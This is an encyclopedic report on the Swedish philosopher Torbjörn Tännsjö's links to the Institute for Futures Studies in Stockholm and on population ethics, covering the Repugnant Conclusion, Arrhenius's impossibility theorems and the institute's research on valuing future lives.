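# Torbjörn Tännsjö and population ethics at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm

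## Tännsjö, the institute and the record of his involvement

Torbjörn Tännsjö (born 1946) is a Swedish moral philosopher who defends hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that an act is right if and only if no alternative would produce a greater total of pleasure minus suffering. He has also written for more than twenty years on population ethics, the study of how to judge outcomes and choices that differ in which people exist and how many. The Institute for Futures Studies (IFFS) in Stockholm also does research in this field, and its director, the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, has published with him.

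Tännsjö writes with the institute's researchers, according to the records of its two main projects on future people, which together span 2015 to 2023. But those records do not show that he held a post at the institute, was a member of either project or gave a talk at any of the projects' events.

### Tännsjö's career

Tännsjö became Kristian Claëson Professor of Practical Philosophy at Stockholm University in 2002. Practical philosophy is the Scandinavian name for ethics, political philosophy and related subjects. He had held a chair in the same subject in Gothenburg from 1995 to 2001. Before that he was a docent, roughly a senior lecturer, in Stockholm, and a researcher in political philosophy at the Swedish research council for the humanities and social sciences. Much of his later work is in medical ethics. He became an affiliated professor at the medical university Karolinska Institutet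 in 2007 and sat on the ethics council of the National Board of Health and Welfare.

Tännsjö's most relevant book for this report is *Hedonistic Utilitarianism* (1998), which defends the classical form of the theory. He has also defended moral realism, the view that there are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks, and argued for a world government.

Tännsjö's retirement date is slightly uncertain. Stockholm University lists him as emeritus from 2014, but the Swedish Collegium for Advanced Study's profile of him, written for his stay there in 2015–16, calls him professor and gives 2016 as his expected retirement date. The later date is probably more accurate, since the Collegium was describing his position at the time. On either date, he had left his chair before the institute's largest programme on future generations began in 2018.

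### From total happiness to the Repugnant Conclusion

To apply hedonistic utilitarianism, one adds up the pleasure each available act would bring to everyone, subtracts the suffering it would cause, and compares the totals. Promises, rights and equality matter only through their effects on these totals.

If the same people will exist whatever the agent does, ranking outcomes by total happiness gives the same order as ranking them by average happiness, because every total is divided by the same number. The two rankings can differ when the choice also affects how many people there will be, since a total can grow either because lives get better or because there are more of them.

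That second route leads to what the British philosopher Derek Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion: for any large population with excellent lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. On a scale where 0 marks a life in which pleasure and suffering exactly cancel, ten billion people with a lifetime welfare of 100 each have a total welfare of one trillion. A population with a welfare of 1 each matches that total at one trillion people and exceeds it with one more, even though average welfare is 1 instead of 100.

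The argument doesn't depend on these figures. If *n* people have welfare *w*, then at any lower positive level *e*, every population larger than *n* × *w* / *e* has greater total welfare. If *e* is 0.01 instead of 1, the threshold in the example rises from one trillion people to 100 trillion.

The Repugnant Conclusion is a claim about which outcome is better, but hedonistic utilitarianism, as a theory of right action, implies that anyone who had to choose between the two futures ought to choose the crowded one. Most people who meet this result see it as a problem for the theory. Tännsjö does not, and he titled his 2002 article on the subject "Why We Ought to Accept the Repugnant Conclusion".

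### The institute and its turn to future generations

The Institute for Futures Studies (2021) describes itself as an independent research foundation funded by contributions from the Swedish government and by external research grants. One large grant came from Riksbankens Jubileumsfond, a Swedish foundation that supports research in the humanities and social sciences. It funded "Climate Ethics and Future Generations" (the Climate Ethics programme), which the institute hosted from 2018 to 2023 and which had cost 24.6 million kronor by the end of May 2021.

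The institute's board approves a research programme that guides its work for several years at a time. Arrhenius (2016) set out the eighth programme, for 2015–2020, in *Which Future?*. The institute's statutes already committed it to long-term analysis and to "an open and wide-ranging discussion of risks and opportunities" in future society. Arrhenius put responsibility to future generations first among the programme's themes, ahead of democracy and new technologies.

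His reasons are partly practical. High-level nuclear waste needs isolation for something like 100,000 years, and today's climate policy will shape living conditions far into the future. He also gives a philosophical reason, which explains why an institute for futures studies would hire moral philosophers. Most theories of justice concern how to share benefits and burdens within a given group of people. Decisions about the far future affect how many people will live and who they will be, so there is no given group to start from, and one cannot simply apply the principles that govern relations between contemporaries.

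Arrhenius then takes classical utilitarianism as his example and concludes that it implies a duty to bring about an enormous population with lives barely worth living. He finds this supposed duty repugnant and treats that as a powerful reason to reject utilitarianism. Arrhenius, the institute's director, and Tännsjö therefore take opposite sides on the central question. Their disagreement by itself is little evidence of whether Tännsjö had a place at the institute, because the institute wanted people to argue about this question.

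### Posts and project membership

The career summary that Stockholm University publishes for Tännsjö lists no post at IFFS. This is some evidence that he held none, because the summary is detailed enough to include a single autumn term at the Swedish Collegium in 2008 and a seat on the board of an ethics programme in Oslo that closed in 2011. However, its most recent items date from 2019, so it is no guide to the years after that. *Who Cares?* (Tännsjö, 2021), an article on the pandemic, global heating and the future of humanity, gives Stockholm University as his only affiliation. This is weaker evidence about the later years, though the article's subject is very close to the institute's own.

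The first of the two projects ran from 2015 to 2018 with money from the Swedish Research Council. Tännsjö is not among the four members listed on the Institute for Futures Studies' project page, *Valuing future lives*: Krister Bykvist (the project leader), Arrhenius, Tim Campbell and Julia Mosquera.

The Climate Ethics programme was much bigger, with more than 40 researchers over its lifetime, and is far better documented. The fullest document is the Institute for Futures Studies' *2021 Report and Self-Evaluation of the Program Climate Ethics and Future Generations* (2021), which Arrhenius and his two co-leaders wrote for the funder. An appendix lists the researchers the programme paid in each year from 2018 to 2021, including people on a tenth of a full-time contract. Tännsjö is in none of the four lists. They leave out anyone whose salary came entirely from elsewhere, and a retired professor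 might well take part without pay, so his absence doesn't prove that he wasn't involved.

Tännsjö is also absent from the list of visiting researchers, which has sixteen entries between May 2018 and February 2020. The list includes short stays, such as a three-day visit by the American philosopher Larry Temkin. But Tännsjö already lives and works in Stockholm, so he would have little need to be a visitor.

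### Talks and workshops

By the summer of 2021 the Climate Ethics programme had held 20 workshops and two conferences, and the Institute for Futures Studies had put on 29 public seminars connected with it. The institute lists names for all of these events, and Tännsjö's is not among them. The strength of this evidence varies by event. The list for the December 2019 workshop on incommensurability (the question of whether some values resist ranking against each other) includes some thirty people who came without giving a talk. There is also a participant list for a February 2020 workshop on the non-identity problem (the puzzle that a choice can seem to wrong future people who would not have existed without it), in which several philosophers from Stockholm University took part. One can be fairly confident that Tännsjö had no formal part in either workshop.

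For other events the institute recorded only the speakers. One of these was the December 2018 workshop on population ethics and uncertainty, which was about as close to Tännsjö's interests as any event in the programme. He could have attended without appearing in the record.

The Institute for Futures Studies' *Climate Ethics and Future Generations* (2023) is the schedule of the programme's final conference, held at Långholmen in Stockholm on 6–8 September 2023. It lists eighteen speakers but not the other attendees. In the closing talk, the Oxford philosopher John Broome attacked one of the best-known arguments for the Repugnant Conclusion. Tännsjö would have been an obvious person to reply, but he has no role in the schedule.

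In October 2018, outside the programme, the institute hosted a discussion of a book by Andreas Bummel on a world parliament, a proposal close to Tännsjö's case for world government. The Institute for Futures Studies' *Open seminar* (2018) lists the speakers as Bummel and two others, a sociologist and a political scientist, but not Tännsjö.

All of these event records date from 2018 or later. Tännsjö had held his chair in the same city since 2002, so the institute may well have invited him to speak between then and 2018. The programme's files cannot confirm this or rule it out.

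The seminar where institute researchers engage with Tännsjö's arguments is run by a university rather than the institute. Stockholm University's *The Joint Stockholm-Uppsala Seminar in Practical Philosophy* announces a paper by Campbell, of IFFS, that responds to an article by Tännsjö. The dispute concerns prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Tännsjö objects that on this view it can be morally better not to live a life that is worth living for the person who lives it.

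Suppose a life contains 11 units of pleasure and 10 of suffering. Tännsjö counts a life as worth living for the person living it if and only if it has a net surplus of happiness, and this one has a surplus of 1. If a prioritarian gives the bad moments double weight, the balance becomes 11 − 20 = −9, and on that weighting it would have been morally better had the life not been lived.

Campbell replies by changing the test for when a life is worth living, using ideas from Parfit. He argues that if the revised test is right, utilitarianism has the same awkward implication, and Tännsjö's objection no longer favours one theory over the other. Campbell is a member of both institute projects and his reply engages seriously with Tännsjö's work, but that does not make Tännsjö a participant in either project.

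Tännsjö appears as a speaker in his own department's seminar at Stockholm University, the *Higher seminar in practical philosophy*, with a paper called "The Conservative Argument" and the philosopher Helen Frowe as commentator.

### Publications

Publications provide positive evidence of Tännsjö's involvement. He co-authored two of the 203 publications that the Institute for Futures Studies counted towards the Climate Ethics programme in 2021: the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry on the Repugnant Conclusion, with Arrhenius, and a short article on the same subject in *Utilitas*, with a large group.

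Being on the list does not show that someone belonged to the programme, although the heading describes its contents as publications by the programme's researchers. An item qualified if one of its authors was a member, so the list includes many outsiders. Peter Singer, for instance, appears as a co-author of an article on the Paris Agreement, written with the political theorist Simon Caney and many others.

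The encyclopedia entry is also older than the institute's projects. Arrhenius cites its autumn 2010 edition in a footnote to the research programme for 2015–2020, which includes Tännsjö only under "et al." Arrhenius and Tännsjö were therefore writing together before either project began, and when the institute took up population ethics, their joint work came to count among its results.

Besides Arrhenius, Tännsjö has published with Folke Tersman, a professor of philosophy at Uppsala. The University of Gothenburg's *Gothenburg Democracy Talks* lists Tersman as deputy director of IFFS and as co-author with Tännsjö of *Folk & vilja* (2020), a defence of democracy. In the year the book came out, Tersman also helped organise a workshop at IFFS on the use of simulation models in policymaking. Tännsjö has no recorded position at the institute, but his connection to it is close, since he has published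 with both its director and its deputy director, on two quite different subjects.

Tännsjö's involvement continued after the Climate Ethics programme ended. In February 2025 the Swedish journal Filosofisk tidskrift (2025) ran a symposium on his book about world government, with three commentators and a reply from him. The commentators included Emil Andersson, whom the programme had hired for a year in 2021, and Eva Erman, who had taken part in its opening conference in 2018 and in a workshop on democracy and future generations in 2020.

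## The joint work on the Repugnant Conclusion

### The book and the encyclopedia entry

Before Arrhenius and Tännsjö wrote together, Arrhenius contributed a chapter on the paradoxes of future generations to *The Repugnant Conclusion* (Ryberg and Tännsjö, 2004). Tännsjö edited the collection with Jesper Ryberg, a philosopher at Roskilde University in Denmark. Its essays discuss whether and how to avoid the conclusion, and the publisher described it as the first volume devoted entirely to that subject. Tännsjö's own chapter, *Why We Ought To Accept The Repugnant Conclusion*, has the same title as his 2002 article.

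Two years later the three men published the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Repugnant Conclusion* (2006). The Institute for Futures Studies' publication list, *Gustaf Arrhenius*, records a revision in 2010, another in 2017 after renewed peer review, and a 2021 version with Tännsjö and Tim Campbell of IFFS as co-authors. In a talk, *Climate Change, Risk, and Population Ethics* (2015), Arrhenius said he had become the institute's director a year earlier. By then he had been working with Tännsjö for about ten years.

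The authors disagree about the conclusion, but little of their disagreement appears in the entry. The entry sets out one argument that leads to the conclusion and sorts the responses into eight groups, the last of which is accepting it.

### The mere addition argument in numbers

The argument comes from Parfit. Population A has ten billion people with a welfare of 100 each. Population A+ has the same people at the same welfare, plus ten billion more at 40. The additional people have lives worth living and their existence doesn't affect the others, so it is hard to see how A+ could be worse than A.

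Population B has as many people as A+, twenty billion, but they all have 75. Each member of the original group has 25 less than in A+, and each newcomer has 35 more. Average welfare is 75 instead of 70, total welfare is 1.5 trillion instead of 1.4 trillion, and there is no inequality. B therefore looks better than A+. If A+ is not worse than A, and any two populations are comparable, then B is better than A.

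The same two steps can be repeated from B by adding twenty billion people at 30 and then levelling all forty billion at 56.25. If every round doubles the population and lowers welfare by a quarter in this way, after sixteen rounds there are about 655 trillion people with a welfare just above 1. By the same reasoning, their world is better than A. This is the Repugnant Conclusion, reached without assuming that total happiness is what matters.

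Someone might doubt that adding people is harmless, so in Tännsjö's version the addition also benefits those who already exist, for example by raising the first group's welfare from 100 to 101 as the newcomers arrive. The philosopher Michael Huemer later named this move "benign addition". Anyone who rejects it has to say that a change can be for the worse even though everyone who would have existed anyway gains and everyone else gets a life worth living.

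Rocché, in *About the Badness of Existence and the Prospect of Extinction*, sets out the paradox as four claims that cannot all be true. Adding worthwhile lives does not make things worse. Of two populations of the same size, one with a higher average and more equality is better. "Better than" is transitive, meaning that if B is better than A+ and A+ is better than A, then B is better than A. And the Repugnant Conclusion is false. The encyclopedia's eight kinds of response differ in what they give up:

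| Response | Where it breaks the argument |
|---|---|
| New ways of adding up welfare | The average view refuses the first addition, since the average falls from 100 to 70. Other views in this group may refuse only later additions. |
| New ways of comparing welfare | Some levelling step fails, because no quantity of lesser goods makes up for the loss of life's best things. |
| Counting people differently according to when or whether they exist | On one version both steps pass, but a direct comparison of A with B counts only the original ten billion, who are worse off in B. |
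| Revising the idea of a life worth living | The addition fails, because no life has positive welfare. |
| Rejecting transitivity | Both steps pass, but B need not be better than A. |
| Appeal to other values, such as desert | Additions fail once the newcomers get far less than they deserve. |
| Accepting that no theory is satisfactory | It singles out no step. |
| Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion | Nowhere. |

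Each way of avoiding the conclusion has a drawback. A critical-level view, for example, subtracts a fixed amount from the welfare of each life before adding up the results. With a critical level of 20, newcomers at 40 count in favour of A+, as do those in the next two rounds, at 30 and 22.5. Newcomers in the fourth round, at about 17, count against it. Each life in the final world counts as roughly −19, so that world is far worse than A.

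But on the same view, ten people at +10 count as −100 in total, while one person at −50 counts as −70. So it would be better to add the one miserable person than the ten whose lives are worth living. Arrhenius calls this kind of result the Sadistic Conclusion, and the average view implies it too.

Giving up transitivity seems a smaller concession because it keeps both steps, but it can leave no permissible choice. If A+ is better than A, B better than A+, and A better than B, every option is worse than some other, so a theory that requires choosing an outcome at least as good as all the alternatives permits none of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arrhenius has reformulated the argument in terms of what one ought to choose, without using transitivity, and the result is a dilemma in which every available act is wrong.

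### Tännsjö's case for acceptance

In *Why We Ought to Accept the Repugnant Conclusion* (2002), Tännsjö took the stepwise argument as a reason to believe the conclusion. *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the Repugnant Conclusion* (Tännsjö 2020) restates and extends that case. Tännsjö's positive reasons are the argument itself and the failure to find a reasonable theory that avoids the conclusion. He also tries to show that the opposing intuition, that A must be better than Z, the crowded world at the end of the sequence, is not good evidence.

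Tännsjö tests an intuition through what he calls cognitive psychotherapy, learning where the intuition comes from and seeing whether it survives. It may disappear, or it may persist but lose its force as evidence, just as a stick in water still looks bent to someone who knows optics.

One suspect source of the reaction to Z is self-interest, since people may be asking which world they would like to live in rather than which world is better. Another is the difficulty of imagining large numbers. Nobody can picture billions of billions of lives, so people react to a much smaller number.

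Tännsjö also thinks readers misjudge how good ordinary lives are. He imagines people who spend a third of their lives asleep, a third depressed by anxiety, bereavement or unrequited love, and a third quite happy. They might end up at +1 hedon, his unit of happiness. If so, people in Z live much as people in well-ordered countries do now, while the lives of people in A are hard to imagine.

These points differ in strength. The one about numbers undermines any intuitive verdict on Z, including a favourable one. Tännsjö accepts this, and says that anyone who finds Z intuitively better has probably derived that view from a theory, so it isn't evidence either. The stepwise argument is therefore the only positive support for the claim that Z is better. The claim about ordinary lives is harder to accept than it looks. If an ordinary life ends at +1, a little more misery would make it not worth living,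 and Tännsjö accepts that many lives may already be below zero. Readers who are confident that their own lives are well worth living will not picture Z as he does.

Parfit's objection still stands after all of this, because it concerns what people in Z lack. From A to Z, the best things in life disappear until only "muzak and potatoes" are left, and Parfit thought that no number of such lives makes up for the loss. In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Parfit (2016) defended a strong form of this view, on which some goods are better than any amount of others.

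Tännsjö replies with an example in which A consists of ten billion blue whales, never hungry or worried, with 1,000 hedons each over eighty years, and Z consists of ordinary people at +1, who have music, friendship and the other higher goods. A still has the happier lives, but the higher goods are all in Z, and few would insist that A is better. He concludes that the objection concerns higher goods, not large numbers or the Repugnant Conclusion itself.

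The whale example shows that some instances of the Repugnant Conclusion are acceptable, but not that Mozart for ten billion is worse than muzak for a vast crowd. That leaves the matter unsettled, because the conclusion is a claim about every excellent population. As Tännsjö notes, one excellent population that no crowd could surpass would make it false.

Tännsjö's second reply is stronger. He suggests that if higher pleasures matter more, they can be given extra weight. But with any finite weight, enough people with only lesser pleasures would still outweigh the higher ones, so Parfit needs the view that no amount of lesser goods can do so. Parfit conceded that this is hard to defend, since quality declines smoothly from Mozart through Haydn to music a little less good. Arrhenius has a similar proof about days of different quality, which helps Tännsjö on this point. If some number of excellent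 days is better than any number of muzak-and-potato days, then a smooth sequence between them must contain two kinds of day that differ by as little as a pinprick, yet some number of the better kind is better than any number of the other.

It does not help Tännsjö with what Arrhenius calls the Very Repugnant Conclusion, on which a world with any number of terrible lives can be better than one with only excellent lives, if it also contains enough lives barely worth living. Suppose ten billion people have a welfare of −100 each. On a total view, adding slightly more than two trillion people at +1 makes that world better than one with only ten billion people at +100.

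Tännsjö answers that someone with a very low lifetime total need not be in agony. They could live for many centuries and fall slightly below zero over each stretch the length of an ordinary life. He grants that the case may seem repugnant if the people suffer terribly at every moment, and suggests that those who think so can give intense suffering more weight. Again this changes only the numbers, since the crowd has to exceed 1,001 trillion if suffering counts a thousand times as much. The adjustment doesn't help someone who thinks that no crowd of barely worthwhile lives could justify those ten billion.

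Tännsjö told Richard Marshall, in an interview for the website 3:AM, that the American news site Vox commissioned a piece from him defending the Repugnant Conclusion, edited it with him and then dropped it. He said the editor in chief feared that readers would take it as an attack on abortion rights, which Tännsjö supports.

### An impossibility theorem for those who accept the conclusion

The encyclopedia's section on acceptance ends with a warning that other impossibility results do not depend on avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion. These results are Arrhenius's. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, aimed one of them, his sixth theorem, at people who accept the conclusion. Earlier theorems had all included a condition that ruled the conclusion out, and someone like Tännsjö could simply reject that condition. The sixth has a weaker one in its place,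 the last of these five:

- **Egalitarian Dominance.** If two populations are the same size, and one is perfectly equal with everyone in it better off than everyone in the other, it is better.
- **General Non-Extreme Priority.** There is some number of people such that raising that many from very low positive welfare to very high welfare makes up for a slight loss to one other person, however badly off.
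- **Non-Elitism.** A slight loss to one better-off person is acceptable if it brings enough worse-off people up to that person's new level.
- **Weak Non-Sadism.** There is some number of bad lives such that adding them is never better than adding lives worth living, however many of the latter there are.
- **Weak Quality Addition.** Whatever population already exists, there is some group of excellent lives, and some number of terrible lives, such that adding the excellent group is at least as good as adding the terrible lives plus any number of lives barely worth living.

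The conflict arises if the existing population consists of the bad lives mentioned in Weak Non-Sadism. Weak Quality Addition then supplies an excellent group and some terrible lives. The argument starts from the world that contains the bad lives and the excellent group.

1. Replace the bad lives with an enormous crowd of people whose lives are barely worth living. By Weak Non-Sadism, this is no worse.
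2. Lower the excellent lives little by little, each time raising many people in the crowd, until everyone is equal at a very low positive level. By Non-Elitism, this is no worse. Then raise everyone very slightly, which Egalitarian Dominance counts as strictly better.
3. Pick out as many people as there were bad and terrible lives, and lower them to those levels in slight steps. At each step, raise a fixed number of others to very high welfare. By General Non-Extreme Priority, this is no worse.
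4. Use Non-Elitism again to level the people just raised with the rest of the crowd.

The final world contains the original bad lives, the terrible lives and a huge number of lives barely worth living. It is better than the first world, which contradicts Weak Quality Addition. The argument assumes transitivity and that a finite number of slight losses can turn a good life into a terrible one. Some people who believe in superior goods deny the second assumption.

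A total utilitarian accepts the first four conditions and rejects Weak Quality Addition, because enough marginal lives at +1 outweigh any fixed number of terrible ones. For Tännsjö this is hardly a further concession, since he already accepts the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Arrhenius, however, calls Weak Quality Addition "intuitively very compelling".

Arrhenius (2017), in *Précis Population Ethics*, considers whether the theorems support moral nihilism, the view that moral questions have no correct answers. If nihilism were true, it would not be wrong to waste the earth's resources and leave misery behind, which he also finds very hard to accept. He draws no final conclusion but suggests that ethics may have to give up some entrenched ways of thinking.

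His illustration in the same essay is weaker than the theorem. He compares ten billion people per generation whose lives are barely worth living with one billion whose lives are very good, and says that many classical theories imply the larger population is better. Total utilitarianism implies this only if the very good lives are less than ten times as good as the others. If they are 100 times as good, it implies that the smaller population is better.

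### The 2021 statement in *Utilitas*

Tännsjö can also argue that the theorems support the Repugnant Conclusion, if the other conditions are more certain than the claim that it is repugnant. *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021) lists this among several routes to a shared position and cites him for it. Its 29 authors agree on three claims. First, a theory can imply the Repugnant Conclusion and still be adequate. Second, the fact that many plausible principles imply it is no reason to doubt that ethics exists or is coherent. Third, other properties of a theory matter and may be decisive.

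The authors do not endorse the Repugnant Conclusion, and they disagree about the arguments for their position. Some distrust intuitions about huge numbers, some think the choice between A and Z will never arise in practice, and some doubt that "a life worth living" is well enough defined for the question to have an answer.

Tännsjö signed the paper with Stockholm University as his affiliation, but Arrhenius was not a signatory. Four signatories gave IFFS as an affiliation: Campbell, Orri Stefánsson, Dean Spears and Johan Gustafsson. Campbell was a member of the Climate Ethics programme. A 2021 volume of the programme's papers from the institute includes contributions by Campbell, Spears, Stefánsson and three other signatories: Katie Steele, Nicholas Lawson and John Broome. The contributors were not necessarily all members of the programme, but several of Tännsjö's co-signatories were working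 with the institute at the time.

One reader objected online that the article contains little argument and relies on the authority of its signatories. This is partly fair, since 29 signatures are not evidence that a moral claim is true, and each supporting argument gets only a paragraph. But the article's first claim is substantive, and it conflicts with the way Arrhenius and many others had used the Repugnant Conclusion to reject theories.

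Spears went further in a comment on *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology*, a forum post by elliottthornley (2021) about extending the theorems to risky choices. He wrote that a satisfactory population ethics is possible if philosophers stop treating avoidance of the Repugnant Conclusion as necessary. elliottthornley agreed that a theory which implies the conclusion can still be satisfactory. However, accepting the conclusion is not enough to escape Arrhenius's sixth theorem, because one can accept it and still hold Weak Quality Addition, in which case the contradiction remains.

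## The institute's research on how to value future lives

### Six assumptions under review

Someone who meets Arrhenius's theorems can reject one of the conditions, as Tännsjö does, or question the framework behind them. Krister Bykvist's project "Valuing future lives" (2015–2018) questioned the framework. Its members thought that the large literature on the paradoxes had remained inconclusive because philosophers took too much for granted. On the project's page, the Institute for Futures Studies names six assumptions to test:

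- Existing neither benefits nor harms the person who exists.
- It makes sense to speak of very high and very low well-being, and of very small differences in it.
- Population ethics is mainly about judging a population by the well-being of its members.
- A theory either meets a condition of adequacy or fails it, and a theory that fails must go.
- Philosophers need to settle on one theory, and be certain of it, before they turn to practical problems.
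- The value of population changes has no direct bearing on democratic decisions, because democracy considers only the preferences of people who exist now.

The all-or-nothing rule for theories matters most for Tännsjö's position. If avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is a condition of adequacy, the rule eliminates total utilitarianism at once. The Climate Ethics programme later explored an alternative in which the conditions are ideals that a theory can meet to varying degrees. The Repugnant Conclusion then becomes a drawback to weigh against the drawbacks of other theories. This weighing is hard because it requires judging whether it is worse to imply the Repugnant Conclusion or the Sadistic Conclusion.

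In May 2016 the project held a two-day workshop on deontological approaches, which judge acts partly by duties, claims or rights, not only by the value of outcomes. The schedule, *Workshop on deontological approaches to population ethics*, includes talks on risk, collective responsibility and distributive justice between generations. Johann Frick of Princeton spoke on the procreation asymmetry, the view that a possible life's misery counts against creating it but its happiness does not count in favour. On his account, reasons to make people happy depend on those people existing, much as a reason to keep promises is not a reason to make more of them.

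If Frick were right, the extra happy lives in a crowded world would give nobody a reason to create that world. Bykvist and Tim Campbell, who commented on the talk, later argued that Frick's account does not explain the asymmetry. If they are right, the total view has one fewer rival, though other defences of the asymmetry may do better.

### The Climate Ethics programme

Riksbankens Jubileumsfond gave 40.93 million kronor for the research. In its final report to the funder, the Institute for Futures Studies lists a core team of 33 researchers, 32 workshops, four conferences and 231 scientific articles. The work covered population ethics, climate justice, and how to move from theory to practice. In population ethics, the institute writes, "most results have been negative".

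According to the abstracts in the Institute for Futures Studies' *Population Ethics and the Non-Identity Problem*, Arrhenius argued at a February 2020 workshop on the problem that appeals to future people's rights, or to harms that make nobody worse off, share the counterintuitive implications of an older theory that adjusts welfare for desert. Per Algander of Uppsala examined contractualism, which tests acts by whether people could reasonably reject the principles behind them. He thought its most promising version weighs people's claims against each other, but that doing so brings back the Repugnant Conclusion.

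Two speakers disagreed about whether uncertainty makes the non-identity problem less serious. Suppose a government can deplete a resource or conserve it, and a particular possible person has the same tiny chance of being born either way. If born, her welfare would be 50 after depletion and 80 after conservation. Before the choice, conservation gives her the better prospect, even though anyone born after depletion would almost certainly not have existed under conservation. Teruji Thomas of Oxford disputed the claim, which he attributed to Melinda Roberts among others, that uncertainty largely defuses the problem. Roberts argued that an appeal to expected utility, which weights each outcome by its probability, is tempting but ultimately unsatisfactory. The Institute for Futures Studies included her paper in its 2020 collection of the programme's work.

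### Impossibility under risk

The programme held a workshop on population ethics and uncertainty in December 2018. Arrhenius and the philosopher Orri Stefánsson had been working on the subject since at least May 2017, when they presented their results at IFFS. Their paper appeared online in 2023 and in a journal issue in 2025.

Bringing in risk offered some hope of avoiding the impossibility results, because the original theorems cover only outcomes that are known for sure. A consistent ranking of gambles might exist even if no consistent ranking of populations does, just as some games have an equilibrium only if the players may randomise. That would be enough in practice, because no real policy has a certain outcome.

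In *Population ethics under risk*, Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2023) show that the hope fails if one accepts a very modest principle. They start from a simple theorem with three conditions. Under Egalitarian Dominance, an equal population is better than another of the same size in which everyone is worse off. Under Quantity, a larger population can make up for a slight loss of welfare. Under Quality, some group of excellent lives is at least as good as any number of lives barely worth living.

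The contradiction comes from a sequence of populations that starts with that excellent group. Each step lowers welfare slightly and adds enough people for the new population to be at least as good as the one before, until everyone has a very low positive welfare. A final step raises everyone's welfare a little, so that their lives are still barely worth living. By Egalitarian Dominance, this last population is strictly better than the one before it, and so better than the excellent group, which contradicts Quality.

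Each option is now a gamble on a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, every option leads to the same population, whatever that is. If it lands tails, each option leads to a different step in the sequence. The modest principle is state-wise dominance, under which an option is at least as good overall if it is at least as good however the coin lands, and better overall if it is also strictly better on one possible result. Every comparison in the sequence then also holds between the gambles, which leads to the same contradiction. The same method turns any impossibility theorem about populations into one about gambles.

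One can resist the theorem by rejecting dominance, for instance because a fair distribution of chances matters in itself. Arrhenius and Stefánsson therefore prove another theorem without dominance. Under one of its conditions, a somewhat lower chance of an excellent population can be acceptable if the alternative outcome contains enough extra lives barely worth living. The other condition limits such trades. The two conflict if one repeats the trade often enough. Average utilitarianism violates the first condition and total utilitarianism the second.

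The simple theorem does not undermine Tännsjö's view, because he already rejects Quality. But risk creates a new problem for total utilitarians who rank options by expected total welfare. Suppose one option guarantees ten billion people a welfare of 100 each, a total of one trillion. The other has a 99% chance of producing ten billion people at −100 and a 1% chance of producing a huge population at +1. If that huge population exceeds 199 trillion, the gamble has the higher expected total and therefore ranks as better. Even if the chance of the bad outcome rises to 99.9999%, a population of about two million trillion is enough. Arrhenius and Stefánsson call this implication the Risky Very Sadistic Conclusion.

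The label is a little unfair, as they partly concede. A total utilitarian regards the miserable population as the worst possible result and accepts a high risk of it only for the sake of an even larger good. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson made the related objection that the result follows from expected utility theory in general and is not specific to population. It applies to any theory that uses expected values and puts no upper limit on how good an outcome can be. Average utilitarianism, for example, would accept a near-certainty of lives barely worth living for a tiny chance of a sufficiently blissful population.

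Tännsjö's criterion of rightness depends on what acts would actually produce, so it doesn't by itself imply that anyone should take the gamble. Someone who accepts it still needs a way to choose without knowing the outcome, and the obvious way is to compare expected totals. An upper limit on value would block the gamble, but extra happy lives would then eventually add less than their full worth, so the theory would no longer be total utilitarianism. Arrhenius and Stefánsson are sceptical of such limits, though they grant that their results may be a reason to reconsider.

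Other researchers connected with the institute have used risk to argue for the total view. In *Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber (2023) defend the expected sum of utilities as a criterion for choices that involve both risk and changes in population. A total utilitarian can therefore accept the gamble, however unwelcome, as a consequence of some attractive principles.

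The economist Dean Spears also worked on rankings with gaps, in which, for some pairs of populations, neither is at least as good as the other. In *What Forms for Incomplete Population Ethics Does Social Expected Multi-Utility Permit?* (2024), Lederman, Tarsney and Spears study such rankings while keeping a standard axiom of expected utility theory. Allowing gaps is not enough to avoid Arrhenius and Stefánsson's impossibility theorems, because the theorems do not assume that every pair of populations is comparable.

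Simon Knutsson, who is outside the institute, raises a more basic objection. He rejects the idea that gains in one person's happiness can justify another's suffering, and says that Arrhenius's theorems are therefore no problem for views like his. If he is right to reject some of the original conditions, he has no reason to accept the versions of them that involve risk either. Tännsjö cannot make this objection, because adding up everyone's welfare requires such trade-offs.

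### Limiting the principles to realistic populations

The programme's more hopeful result starts from the fact that no policy will ever produce an unlimited number of people. In *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?*, Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2021) suggest two ways policymakers might proceed without first solving the paradoxes.

Rival theories may recommend the same policy. Suppose a poor country invests in the education and status of young women. They have better lives and choose to have fewer children, while faster development and less warming improve later lives. If the lower risk of climate catastrophe also adds more good lives in the long run than the drop in births removes, both average and total wellbeing rise. The authors acknowledge that this rests on favourable assumptions about the facts, but where those assumptions hold, nobody has to choose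 between the theories.

The other suggestion concerns the paradoxes. Many theories calculate a population's value by multiplying average welfare by some function of its size, *g*(*n*). On the total view *g*(*n*) is *n*, and on the average view it is constant. Arrhenius and colleagues let *g*(*n*) equal *n* up to the largest population that could ever matter for policy, and leave open what it equals for larger populations. One candidate for the limit is 10<sup>58</sup>, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate of how many simulated human lives a superintelligence could create with the energy available in the universe.

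If *g*(*n*) stays flat beyond the limit, the Repugnant Conclusion is false. A larger population with everyone at +1 gains no value from its extra size, so it can never be better than a population exactly at the limit with everyone at +100. Within the limit, the theory agrees with total utilitarianism and satisfies versions of the usual conditions restricted to that range. The Sadistic Conclusion returns beyond the limit, but no policymaker would ever face such a case.

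The main objection appears in the paper itself. Suppose an excellent life is worth a hundred lives barely worth living, and the limit is 10<sup>58</sup> lives. Then for every excellent population smaller than 10<sup>56</sup>, some population of lives barely worth living is better and still within the limit. Ten billion excellent lives, for example, are worse than slightly more than a trillion lives barely worth living. Most people who reject the Repugnant Conclusion are probably objecting to that kind of trade-off, which the restriction does not prevent.

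A much lower limit would prevent it. One could reasonably ignore populations of a trillion in a choice about the size of the next generation, but ignoring them is much harder to justify when the choice affects all future generations. The programme's final report leaves open how to justify such limits.

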